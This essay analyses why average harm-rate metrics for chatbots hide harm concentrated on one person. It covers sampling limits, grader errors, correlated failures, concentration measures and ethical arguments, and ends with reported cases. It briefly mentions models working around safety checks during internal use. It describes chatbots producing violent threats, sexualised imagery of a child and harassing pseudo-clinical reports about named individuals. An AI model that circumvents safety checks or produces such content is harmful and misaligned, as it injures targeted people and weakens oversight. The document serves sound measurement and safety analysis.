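# Why average-rate safety metrics miss harm concentrated on one person

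## What a harm rate counts and who can be harmed

Developers of AI chatbots usually summarise a model's safety as a harm rate, which is the number of harmful responses divided by the total number of responses, either in a set of prepared tests or in real use. A response is one output to one request. The harm rate is easy to compare across models, and a low rate means that a typical request is unlikely to produce a harmful response. It does not measure how the harmful responses are distributed among people.

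Suppose a chatbot gives ten million responses in a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. Of the harmful responses, 300 are about one teacher, who has never used the chatbot. A former pupil has spent the day getting it to write insults, false rumours and threats about her, and sending them to her and to parents at her school. This is concentrated harm, where a large share of the harm falls on one person or a small group. The harm rate would be the same if each harmful response had been about a different person.

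A rate of this size is realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports some misbehaviour during internal use, such as working around safety checks to finish a user's task, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", or fewer than 1 in 10,000. However, this kind of misbehaviour is not aimed at a person.

The user is whoever sends the requests. A conversation, which some sources call a session, is a continuous exchange between one user and a model. It can contain one response or several hundred. The target is the person or group that harmful output is about or aimed at. In the example, the pupil is the user and the teacher is the target, but one person can be both, for example when a chatbot encourages a user to starve herself.

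Severity, meaning how bad a harm is for whoever suffers it, is separate from likelihood. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which tests chatbots' advice against the circumstances of particular users, scores each from 1 to 7. For example, telling a victim of domestic violence to confront the abuser alone gets a 7 for likelihood, and a grader then judges the severity separately. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. It found that 79% rely on pass-or-fail proportions and only 36 distinguish levels of severity, 14 of them with a principled justification. A pass-or-fail count treats a crude insult and a credible death threat as equal. Even a graded scale usually applies to one response at a time, but the three-hundredth message about the same teacher may be worse than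 the first for reasons that don't appear in its text.

### How a harm rate is made

Behind every harm rate somebody has chosen which responses to look at, what counts as harmful and what to divide by.

Another language model, called a grader, does most of the labelling. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a grader checks whether company policy disallows each response and the published score is the share that passes. ChatGPT's default model of October 2025 scored 0.706 on threatening harassment, so 29.4% of its responses on that test failed. Anthropic publishes an equivalent figure, called a harmless response rate.

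Graders are decent but imperfect, and when harms are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than there are real harms. In the example, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless responses would raise about 10,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 real harms.

A harm rate depends as much on the definition of harm as on the grader. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts and computed the failure rate under three definitions. The strict one counted only harmful text, the medium one added any failure to refuse, and the broad one also added gibberish. Expected incidents are the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests, so every kind of response counted as a failure adds to the expected total. The rate was a mean over prompts that weighted all 90 equally, although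 real users send some prompts more often than others.

The most direct source of responses for a harm rate is production traffic, meaning real users' requests and the model's responses after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI measures this traffic. For GPT-5.4, the researchers used about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from two weeks in March 2026. A grader labelled only the last response in each sampled stretch of conversation, and the paper reports the results per 100,000 responses.

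The sample used by Williams and colleagues excludes users who have not allowed OpenAI to learn from their data, Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and all API requests. They are open about these exclusions, which have sound privacy and engineering reasons. But a person running a harassment campaign has an obvious motive to use a Temporary Chat or script requests through the API, and nobody outside the company can check how much abuse the filter removes from the sample.

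Sampling also makes harm to one person harder to detect. A random 100,000 of the ten million responses in the example would contain about ten harmful ones, of which about three would concern the teacher. The grader would read each one separately. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If the chatbot gave ten times as many responses, the 300 about the teacher would make up about 1 in 333,000. Harassment in general would still show up in the figures, but the harassment of the teacher would be too rare to meet that limit.

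### Hard tests and real use

Most published harm rates come from prepared prompts. Test makers pick difficult ones because random requests rarely produce harmful responses. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a thousand random requests would most likely produce none, and two models of very different quality would both score 100%.

OpenAI builds its main tests from real conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic", a sentence that also appears in the October 2025 addendum. The card repeats the warning for its tests concerning users under 18. For GPT-Live, a voice model, OpenAI generated test prompts from its safety policies, converted them to speech, and described the results as "not a guide to safety performance across all production traffic".

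The gap is very large. Williams and colleagues give both figures for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Unsafe responses to hard prompts | Unsafe responses in production, per 100,000 | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

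The ratio between the failure rate on hard prompts and the rate in production varies by a factor of twenty among the first four rows, so a reader can't convert one to the other by dividing by a fixed number. The order of the categories also changes. Violence has a far higher failure rate than sexual content on the hard prompts, but its failures are about an eighth as common in production. Non-violent wrongdoing had a perfect score on the hard prompts but 11.4 failures per 100,000 in production.

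A production rate depends on both how the model responds to dangerous requests and how often users make them, but a prepared test measures only the responses. If 1 in 300 real requests resembled the harassment prompts and all the others were harmless, a 21% failure rate on those prompts would become 70 per 100,000 requests overall, which is close to what OpenAI observed.

Hard prompts do not reliably show even whether the rate of unsafe responses rose or fell in production. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe responses about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the hard prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in production. The two rates moved in the same direction in 16 of 27 such comparisons.

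A developer with records from earlier models can do somewhat better. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line through the test scores and production rates of three earlier models, too few for a reliable fit, and used it to estimate the rate for GPT-5.4. For harassment, the line gave 47.6 per 100,000, and the true rate was 63.4. That was closer than the 36.5 from their preferred method, which replays old conversations with the new model. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line gave 0.7 against a true rate of 11.4.

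*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the wording of benchmark prompts with that of ordinary deployment traffic. On a measure of shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and only 0.057 for similarity to ordinary traffic. The paper concludes that a clean benchmark result implies nothing about deployment without an assumption linking the two. It also notes that a benchmark far from ordinary use could still be close to real attacks. The pupil in the example behaves more like an attacker than like an average user, so a hard test might represent his requests rather well. However, it could not show how many people like him there are, or how often each comes back to the same victim.

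Outside researchers seldom see production traffic because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to have them published. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and predicted production rates to within a factor of about three on average, which is useful for estimating a total. For most models, though, the public has only the test scores.

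### Who can be harmed

Harm can concentrate on the user, a group, or a third party outside the conversation, and a harm rate counts all of these together. The harm categories separate them only partly. Of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues track, emotional reliance and self-harm mainly concern the user, and hate concerns protected classes of people. Harassment covers abuse directed at "a person or group", so its rate of 63.4 per 100,000 combines insults to one individual with insults to thousands.

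A user can be harmed by a long run of bad responses, or by one response that would be fine for somebody else. *Safe for Whom?* gives the example of advice to take on a large debt, which is almost certain to harm a person with no income. The developer may not notice the harm, but the user has an account and a history, and can press a button to complain. The developer could check whether 300 harmful responses had gone to one account by counting them.

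Harm to groups is harder to measure. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harm to disabled people designed with their participation, opens with a model telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Overt abuse was rare in its results. Stereotyping was the most common failure, at 42% of what annotators agreed was harmful, and a grader looking for insults would miss much of it. According to the paper, complaints after release are unlikely to reveal everything graders miss, because some of the damage happens at the moment of reading. For example, overly complex text strains a dyslexic reader whether or not they report it.

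One recent paper, *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), reports separate figures for third parties. It tested the kind of assistant that runs on smart glasses, using 2,902 harmful requests paired with video from the wearer's point of view, and sorted the requests by whom the response would hurt. Gemma 4 E4B, an open model from Google, gave unsafe responses to 62.9% of requests that endangered the wearer, 50.7% of those that endangered someone else in view, and 47.8% of those that endangered people outside the scene. Across all requests, the rate was 54.3%.

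In this test the model protected bystanders better than its own user, but developers do consider third parties. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a paper on correcting models while they run, reproduces Anthropic's guidance that its model Claude should weigh the wellbeing of third parties against the wishes of users. The same guidance lists "how many people are affected" among the factors that make a harm worse. The teacher's ordeal is a small harm by that criterion alone, so any concern for her has to come from its severity.

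The test by Han and colleagues also uses types of target, such as a person leaning on a couch. It treats each request separately and does not track whether the same individual comes up again. In real use, a developer needs to know this about third parties, but its ordinary records don't show it. The teacher has no account, so she isn't counted as a user. She cannot give a response a bad rating, and the pupil, who got what he asked for, may well give it a good one. If she complains, it will probably be to the school or the police, who may not know that a chatbot wrote the messages. The developer does have the text of the requests and responses, where her name may appear 300 times, perhaps across several accounts and in several spellings. Before OpenAI's graders read any of the sampled conversations, an automatic step removes identifiable information. This protects the privacy of everyone in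 them, including the teacher, but it also prevents the graders from seeing that the abuse was all about one woman.

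## How an average hides concentrated harm

The harassment of the teacher left the harm rate unchanged. We can see which measures would have changed by inventing one day of use and varying only who gets hurt. In this example deployment, a chatbot gives 10 million responses that day, in 2 million conversations with 1 million users. Of those responses, 1,000 are harmful, and a grader that read each one separately would rate them equally severe.

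In version A of the day, each of the 1,000 harmful responses harms a different person. In version B, 600 harm a different person each, and the other 400 are about one woman who has never used the chatbot. The chatbot wrote those 400 for 200 accounts, two per account, each in a separate conversation. In version C, 600 again harm a different person each, and the other 400 go to one user in one very long conversation, in which the chatbot keeps encouraging him to starve himself.

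| Version | People harmed | Most harmful responses to fall on one person | Where those responses arose | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 1 conversation | 0.01% |
| B | 601 | 400 | 400 conversations, 200 accounts | 0.01% |
| C | 601 | 400 | 1 conversation, 1 account | 0.01% |

A separate harassment rate would not distinguish version B either, because the rate would be the same if the 400 responses had insulted 400 different people.

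### What a random sample picks up

Nobody can read 10 million responses a day, so a developer estimates the harm rate from a random sample. In all three versions, a sample of 10,000 responses contains one harmful response on average. In version B, it contains an average of 0.4 responses about the woman. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the chance of finding exactly k responses about her in a sample as e^(−0.4) × 0.4^k / k!. A sample has a 67% chance of containing none, a 27% chance of containing one, and a 6% chance of containing two or more.

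A single response about her looks like any other isolated failure. It would take at least two to reveal a pattern, and somebody would still have to notice that both concern the same person. They would almost certainly come from different accounts, so only her name would connect them. The odds are the same in version C, but there the two responses would share a conversation number.

A larger sample of 100,000 would contain about four responses about her, and the chance of at least two rises to 91%. It takes less work to set aside the harmless responses and compare the harmful ones with each other, since 40% of the harmful ones are about her. Among ten harmful responses picked at random, there is a 95% chance that at least two would be about her.

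Ten harmful responses are hard to find among the grader's false alarms. If false alarms outnumber real harms by ten to one, as in the teacher's case, ten flagged responses would include two or more about the woman only about 5% of the time.

Sometimes the sample contains no harmful response. At the example deployment's harm rate, this happens with 37% of samples of 10,000. By the rule of three, if something has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. At a true rate p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

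The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any procedure with a reported complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out only a risk above 3%.

If a sample of 10,000 responses contains no harmful ones, the upper limit on the harmful rate is 0.03%. At 10 million responses a day, that allows about 3,000 harmful ones, three times the true number. The same limit applies to harm about any one person, so a sample with nothing harmful about the woman is compatible with about 3,000 harmful responses about her every day. To rule out even 100 a day, the developer would need a sample of about 300,000 responses with nothing harmful about her, and would need to have thought to look for her.

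A test that finds no failures is much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a model that failed on 1 prompt in 100 would get through a 520-prompt test without a failure only 0.5% of the time, while a model that failed on 1 in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time.

### Correlated failures

All these calculations treat each response in the sample as independent evidence. They are too optimistic when failures are correlated, meaning that one failure makes another in the same group more likely.

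Test sets have this problem because their makers often write many prompts from one template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses a standard correction called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

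*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses a more exact method from the social sciences called clustered standard errors. The method adds a term to the usual margin of error for every pair of scores in the same group. A pair widens the margin if both scores are above the average or both are below it. If the scores in a group are always the same, the whole group counts as one observation.

Conversations are groups too, and version C is an extreme case. Suppose the developer samples 2,000 whole conversations, which again makes about 10,000 responses. The sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the long conversation. Samples that miss it contain 0.6 harmful responses on average, so the developer's estimate of the harm rate is on average 40% too low. If the sample does include it, there are more than 400 harmful responses and the estimate is almost 400 times too high. The average estimate over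 thousands of samples would be about right, but a developer draws only one sample.

The variance of the count, which measures how much it changes from sample to sample, is about 160 times what it would be if the responses were chosen independently. These 10,000 responses therefore estimate the harm rate about as precisely as 62 independent ones would. The chance of a sample with no harmful responses also rises from 37% to 55%. The developer could miss the problem because the measured rate would usually be low and fairly steady from day to day, and a margin of error calculated from it would be small.

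The corrections work only if the analyst knows which responses belong together. In version B, only grouping by target would bring together the 400 responses about the woman. Each came from a separate conversation, so grouping by conversation would leave every response on its own, and grouping by account would produce 200 unremarkable pairs.

### Rates for one person

A conditional rate is the harm rate within one kind of case, such as the share of responses naming this woman that are harmful. Suppose the chatbot in version B names her in 500 responses that day, including the 400 harmful ones. Her conditional rate is 80%, or 8,000 times the overall harm rate.

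The overall rate is an average of conditional rates like hers, each weighted by its share of all responses. Responses that name her are 0.005% of the total, so even though 80% of them are harmful, they add only 0.004 percentage points to the overall harm rate. The less often people mention someone, the less the abuse of that person can affect the average.

Researchers already measure rates conditional on the prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question many times and record how often it produces a given behaviour, which they call the question's elicitation probability. Many questions that the model nearly always refuses have a small probability of getting a harmful response, and much of the risk often comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities.

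An average rate of harm understates the risk to someone who asks the same question many times. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, somebody who asks 400 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

A published test of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, shows how an average can hide a high failure rate on a single prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reports that Anthropic tried 328 prompts, with five responses each, and flagged four of the prompts, or 1.2%. One of the four disrupted the model in about half of its responses, and anyone who found that prompt could have used it repeatedly.

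However, a conditional rate needs a count of harmful responses beside it. In version A, a person whom the chatbot named once, in a harmful response, would have a conditional rate of 100%. A celebrity named in 100,000 responses, 400 of them harmful, would have a rate of 0.4% despite receiving as much abuse as the woman in version B.

In real data, too, the number of harmful posts an author writes and the share of their output that is harmful can rank authors differently. *Form Without Function* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, and listed the ten authors with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious posts. The author at the top wrote 22,447 of them, but 35% of that author's output was toxic. The share was at least 94% for the two authors at the bottom of the list.

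### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, the proportion of all harm that falls on the worst-affected person or group. The worst-affected person bears 0.1% of the harm in version A and 40% in versions B and C.

A top share can measure how much of the harm the worst offenders cause or how much the worst-hit targets suffer. The ten Moltbook authors produced 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative and malicious items on the network, but this measures concentration by source, so it doesn't show whether they attacked one victim or thousands. In version B, one target suffers 40% of the harm, although no account causes more than 0.2% of it.

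*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports how much of the AI-made sexual imagery and video posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board, depicted the most targeted people. Of the 2,700 celebrities in its dataset, the ten most targeted accounted for 15.7% of the celebrity material, and the top 50 accounted for 38.4%. If posters had targeted all the celebrities equally, any ten would have accounted for 0.4%.

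However, 56% of the material showed people who were not celebrities, and each of them appeared in only a few items. A top share counts items, so these people would rank last. That ranking could easily be wrong, since one fake video that reaches a woman's colleagues may hurt her more than another image hurts a film star. The measure finds concentrated harm only when many items show the same person.

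A large top share can also come from heavy use alone. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that heavy users dominated fiction writing. One of them revised the same story in more than 30 conversations. Such a user would receive more harmful responses than most people even if every response carried the same risk. A fair comparison therefore sets a person's share of harm against their share of use. If the long conversation in version C had 500 responses, it would account for 0.005% of use and 40% of harm, so heavy use could not explain that share of harm.

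The Lorenz curve, which economists use for incomes, shows every top share at once. To draw it for harm, an analyst ranks people from most to least harmed and plots the running share of harm against the running share of people. For the people harmed in version A, the curve is a straight diagonal. In versions B and C, it reaches 40% at the first person and then rises in a straight line.

The Gini coefficient reduces the curve to one number. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Among the people harmed, it is 0 in version A and 0.40 in versions B and C.

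The Gini coefficient depends heavily on the choice of population. If everyone harmed in versions A and C is a user, the coefficient across all 1 million users is 0.9990 in A and 0.9996 in C. Both are near 1 because 1,000 harmful responses can't be spread evenly over a million people, so even version A looks extremely unequal. Criminologists have the same problem in cities with more streets than burglaries. One remedy is to compare the curve with the most even spread possible, which here is one harmful response each for 1,000 people. With that correction, version A scores 0 and version C scores 0.64. In version B, the woman is not a user, so it is also unclear which population she belongs to.

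The top share is probably the more useful of the two measures for a developer, because it is easy to explain and calculating it identifies the person or account at the top.

### Whether the total is all that matters

Someone could accept this arithmetic but deny that it matters, arguing that a developer should weight each harmful response by its severity and minimize the total. Versions A, B and C each total 1,000 units of harm, so on this view they are equally bad, and a measure that can't tell them apart misses nothing important.

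The total number of harmful responses is a better measure than the rate. If a chatbot went from 10 million responses a day to 20 million and the same 1,000 were harmful, the harm rate would halve without anybody being better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a related point about small chances in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If every component of a nuclear reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe, and engineers ignored such chances, a catastrophe would soon happen if there were enough reactors and components.

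Even a developer who cared only about total harm would want to know who was being harmed, because that shows where to act. Ending one conversation in version C would remove 40% of the harm, while helping any one person in version A would remove 0.1%.

This is a practical reason, however. The three versions could still be equally bad, but only if harms simply add up and it doesn't matter morally how they are distributed.

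Adding up the harm means assuming that 400 harmful responses do one person exactly 400 times the damage of one. They could do more, since a single threat may be easy to dismiss, while hundreds from 200 accounts could make the woman leave her job. They could also do less if she stops reading after the twentieth message, or if the first false rumour has already ruined her reputation.

The total can be much higher or lower. If damage grew with the number of responses raised to the power 1.5, the 400 responses would do 8,000 units of damage, and version B would total 8,600, compared with 1,000 for version A. If damage grew with the square root of the number of responses, the 400 would do 20 units, and version B would total 620.

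The closest evidence comes from surveys of young people, and it is mixed. In *Loneliness, Depressive Mood and Cyberbullying Victimization in Adolescent Victims*, boys whose partners frequently controlled them online had more depressive mood than other boys, but occasional victims did not differ significantly from boys who had never been controlled this way. It looks as if repeated incidents do more harm together than they would separately. But the frequent victims also suffered more cyberbullying of other kinds, which could explain their mood.

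*Recognizing the Frequency of Exposure to Cyberbullying in Children*, a Serbian study, compared children who had been cyberbullied several times with those who had been cyberbullied once. The repeatedly bullied children were 2.6 times as likely to have had at least three injuries in a year that needed a doctor or nurse, but 2.4 times less likely to be irritable almost every day. In *Prevalence and related risks of cyberbullying and its effects on adolescent*, the frequency of harassment was the only statistically significant predictor of mental health after adjusting for other factors. This suggests that repetition matters, but frequency would also predict mental health if each incident added the same amount of harm.

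None of these surveys measures the damage per message or covers anything like 400 messages in a day. It is still an assumption that the damage adds up across messages, and there is no good reason to expect it to hold exactly.

Scoring responses one at a time can also miss serious harm. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but is in severe pain by the end of the day. A grader that judged each turn separately would give every turn a severity of zero, so the total would also be zero.

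Parfit answers that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each turn should get a tiny score instead of zero. In principle, the total would then reflect the harm. But a pass-or-fail grader can't give tiny scores, so it would pass every message in a series of mildly unpleasant ones.

In a second version of the story, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit argues that each torturer still acts wrongly, as a member of a group that together causes great suffering. The 200 accounts in version B are somewhat similar, since none was used to request more than two messages about the woman.

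So a developer who wants an accurate total has to group the harmful responses by person before adding up the harm. This seems the more serious weakness in the argument from total harm, because it doesn't depend on any view about fairness.

The other premise, that distribution has no moral weight, is an ethical claim that philosophers dispute. Utilitarians accept it because they think the importance of a benefit depends only on its size. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* describes an alternative, the Priority View, which holds that "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." If preventing harm counts as a benefit, on this view preventing the four-hundredth harm to someone matters more than preventing the first, because the earlier harms have already made that person worse off.

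The Priority View is different from a belief in equality. Parfit compares it to the way people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, the woman's suffering matters more because of how bad her life has become, whether or not other people are doing better, so making everyone else's life as bad as hers would improve nothing.

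Parfit gives no formula for how much extra weight the worse off should get. One simple choice is to take the square root of each person's well-being before adding. Suppose everybody starts at 1,000 points and each harmful response takes away one point. The woman's loss of 400 points then counts for 13% more than 400 people losing one point each. If everybody starts at 400, so that she loses everything, her loss counts for twice as much as the separate losses. How much difference the Priority View makes therefore depends on how close the harm brings its victim to zero.

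The Priority View also gives no special weight to concentration itself. If the woman were rich and happy, and the people harmed in version A were destitute, it might rank version A as worse. The ranking depends heavily on whether "worse off" refers to her life as a whole or to how she is doing now, because a fortunate person having a terrible week gets priority only in the second sense.

The philosopher Larry Temkin defends the principle that a larger total burden, spread so thinly that nobody's share is substantial, is generally better than a smaller total that falls heavily on a few people. *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, a reply to Temkin, argues that this principle goes too far. In its example, ten people have levels of well-being that run from 1 to 10. A change takes the best-off person from 10 down to 2 and gives each of the others two more points.

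Temkin's principle counts against the change because one person has lost heavily so that nine could gain a little. Yet afterwards the levels run from 2 to 11, and every position in the ranking is better off than before. The reply suggests that special concern for the worst off explains most people's intuitions without leading to this result. If so, we should worry in versions B and C about how badly off the 400 responses leave one person, and the top share is only indirect evidence of that.

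Temkin's principle also causes problems when people apply it many times. In one of Temkin's cases, a rescuer can spare a drowning child brain damage by diving in at once, but a toxic watch battery will slightly pollute a million people's drinking water. The reply puts the child's burden at 10,000 and each drinker's at 1. Temkin's principle favours diving in, although the drinkers' total burden is 100 times the child's. If 30,000 rescuers each make the same choice, every drinker bears a burden of 30,000, three times what each child would have suffered. A safeguard that protects one person by making a chatbot slightly worse for a million users has the same structure, so a developer would have to judge such safeguards together as well as one by one.

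## Cases in which a deployed model harmed one named person

The example deployment is invented, but news reports, court papers and a complaint to a regulator describe cases in which a deployed model harmed a real person. In five such cases, the number of harmful outputs ranges from one to about 7,000. Two of the five are known largely through lawsuits, so much of the public information about them comes from one side.

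### Will Stancil

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. In July 2025, at users' request, it published violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a lawyer and political commentator in Minnesota, and instructions for breaking into his home. "By the end of the day, I'd counted hundreds of these," Stancil told a columnist for The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok*, 2025).

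By Stancil's count, hundreds of users sent the requests. If both of his counts are right, Grok wrote only a few of these posts for the average user. As in version B of the example deployment, no account might have stood out if harmful responses were counted per account.

Musk had announced an improved Grok the Friday before. Stancil noticed that the chatbot now answered the kind of violent prompt it used to refuse, and he asked it what had changed. Grok replied that Musk's recent changes had loosened its filters. That reply is weak evidence, because chatbots can't reliably report how their developers have changed them. The company learned of the problem quickly, since it began deleting the worst posts and then took Grok out of service. It is unclear whether its own monitoring or the public uproar alerted it.

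The posts almost certainly existed, since they were public and Stancil kept screenshots. But the figure of "hundreds" is his own, and nobody seems to have published an independent count.

A harm rate would probably have risen that week, because the same version of Grok was also posting antisemitic rants. The rise would have correctly shown that the model had become worse for everyone, but not that hundreds of the posts were about one man.

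Even a catalogue of AI failures can obscure the harm to the person targeted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1198* names Stancil among those harmed and dates the events to 8 July. But the database's automatic classification is "Exposure to toxic content", which describes what happened to people who read the posts better than what happened to him.

### A stepdaughter in Wyoming

A year later, a woman in her twenties from Wyoming, identified in the case as Jane Doe 4, joined a class action against the same company, by then called SpaceXAI. According to the complaint, as Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes it, her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her. He allegedly made them all from one photograph of her at about age 11 and traded them with others online. News reports of the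 complaint do not give the period over which he allegedly made them.

US law requires internet companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The complaint alleges that SpaceXAI sent one report about Jane Doe 4, in February 2026, after a single especially extreme request. It also alleges that the report contained none of the images and that the company did not supply the stepfather's IP address, although officials asked for it several times. The Center wrote in March that many internet companies submit large numbers of reports without enough information to act on, because the law did not require them to include it.

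These are all allegations. SpaceXAI and the Wyoming investigators did not respond to requests for comment, and the Center declined to comment. The stepfather died by suicide two days after police searched his devices and charged him, so no criminal trial will test the evidence. The figure of 7,000 may still be more reliable than Stancil's "hundreds", because police found the images, according to the complaint as reported in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026).

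Any competent grader would count each of these images as a failure, but a harm rate based on the company's own flags would have depended on whether its system detected them. Ars Technica's summary of the complaint suggests that the system reacted to only one request. If so, the company would have counted one harmful response where there were 7,000, and a per-user list would have shown only one flag for the stepfather. A larger sample would not have helped if the same system had labelled it. SpaceXAI may have flagged more requests internally than it reported, and the plaintiffs would have no way of knowing.

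The plaintiffs' lawyer also says the police told Jane Doe 4 that her stepfather used Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models. People with such aims can try several models, so the one that refuses least may attract a disproportionate number of them.

### Jane Doe and the psychological reports

An unrelated plaintiff, also using the name Jane Doe, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) concerns her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who had come to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. She alleges that he used GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, to write "dozens" of clinical-sounding reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

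One report gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Several reports cited a made-up "Symbolic + Clinical APA hybrid" style, using the initials of the American Psychological Association. Doe told OpenAI that the chatbot let him produce "an overwhelming scale of content that would be impossible without automated tools".

Her accounts of when this began do not quite match. In a November 2025 notice to OpenAI, she wrote that he had been using the technology against her for seven months, or since about April. The *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026), a sworn statement with sample reports and emails attached, puts the start of the reports after July, when she had urged him to seek help. By either account, it went on for months, and it escalated to threatening voicemails before police arrested him in January 2026 on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

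OpenAI received three warnings, one of them from Doe. The first came from its own automated system. On 28 August 2025 the company deactivated the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day. The next day it reversed the decision, told him it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and apologised.

The second warning was a series of emails the man sent to OpenAI's safety team, in which he claimed to be writing 215 scientific papers. One email linked to a report that gave Doe's full name. The company replied about his trouble logging in to his paid account.

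Doe wrote to OpenAI on 13 November. She named the man, described the reports and asked the company to ban him permanently. OpenAI support replied the next day that her notice was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information. She says she heard nothing more, and that later messages from the man showed he still had access.

The August warning is less damning than it first looks, because it was about weapons and nothing in the emails Doe quotes connects it to her. She alleges that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when an employee reviewed and restored it. However, she knows those titles from a screenshot that the account's user sent her around 25 September, four weeks after the review, so the conversations may not have existed yet.

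The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), guesses that the title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. One of the file names the man emailed to OpenAI is about that theory, which supports Volokh's guess.

In a footnote, Doe acknowledges that she has no direct access to the chat logs. She relies on the reports he sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, his emails with OpenAI and the changes she saw in him. The sample reports and the correspondence with OpenAI are attached to her sworn declaration, so there is good evidence that they exist. But she is inferring from them that GPT-4o deepened his delusions, which would make him a victim of the chatbot too.

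The complaint says Doe urged the user in July to stop relying on ChatGPT. But in her attached email of 28 July, she asked him to get an outside perspective and, since he trusted the chatbot, to paste his own message into it with a neutral prompt she supplied. He replied that he had already modified the prompt and "improved it". Some of the reports' bias may therefore come from how he worded his requests, though determining how much would require the logs.

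A criminal court found the man unfit to stand trial. On 8 April 2026 it ordered his release, because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time. OpenAI suspended his account that day. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), the company said it was first informed of the situation that day. This appears to conflict with its reply to Doe five months earlier, unless the company meant that it had just learned of his release. In a statement to Bloomberg Government, reported in *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

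In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a request for an emergency order, Doe asked the court to keep the man off all OpenAI products and to make the company ensure that he had not opened new accounts. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, she also wanted OpenAI to tell her if he tried to regain access and to preserve his logs, but the company agreed only to block the account.

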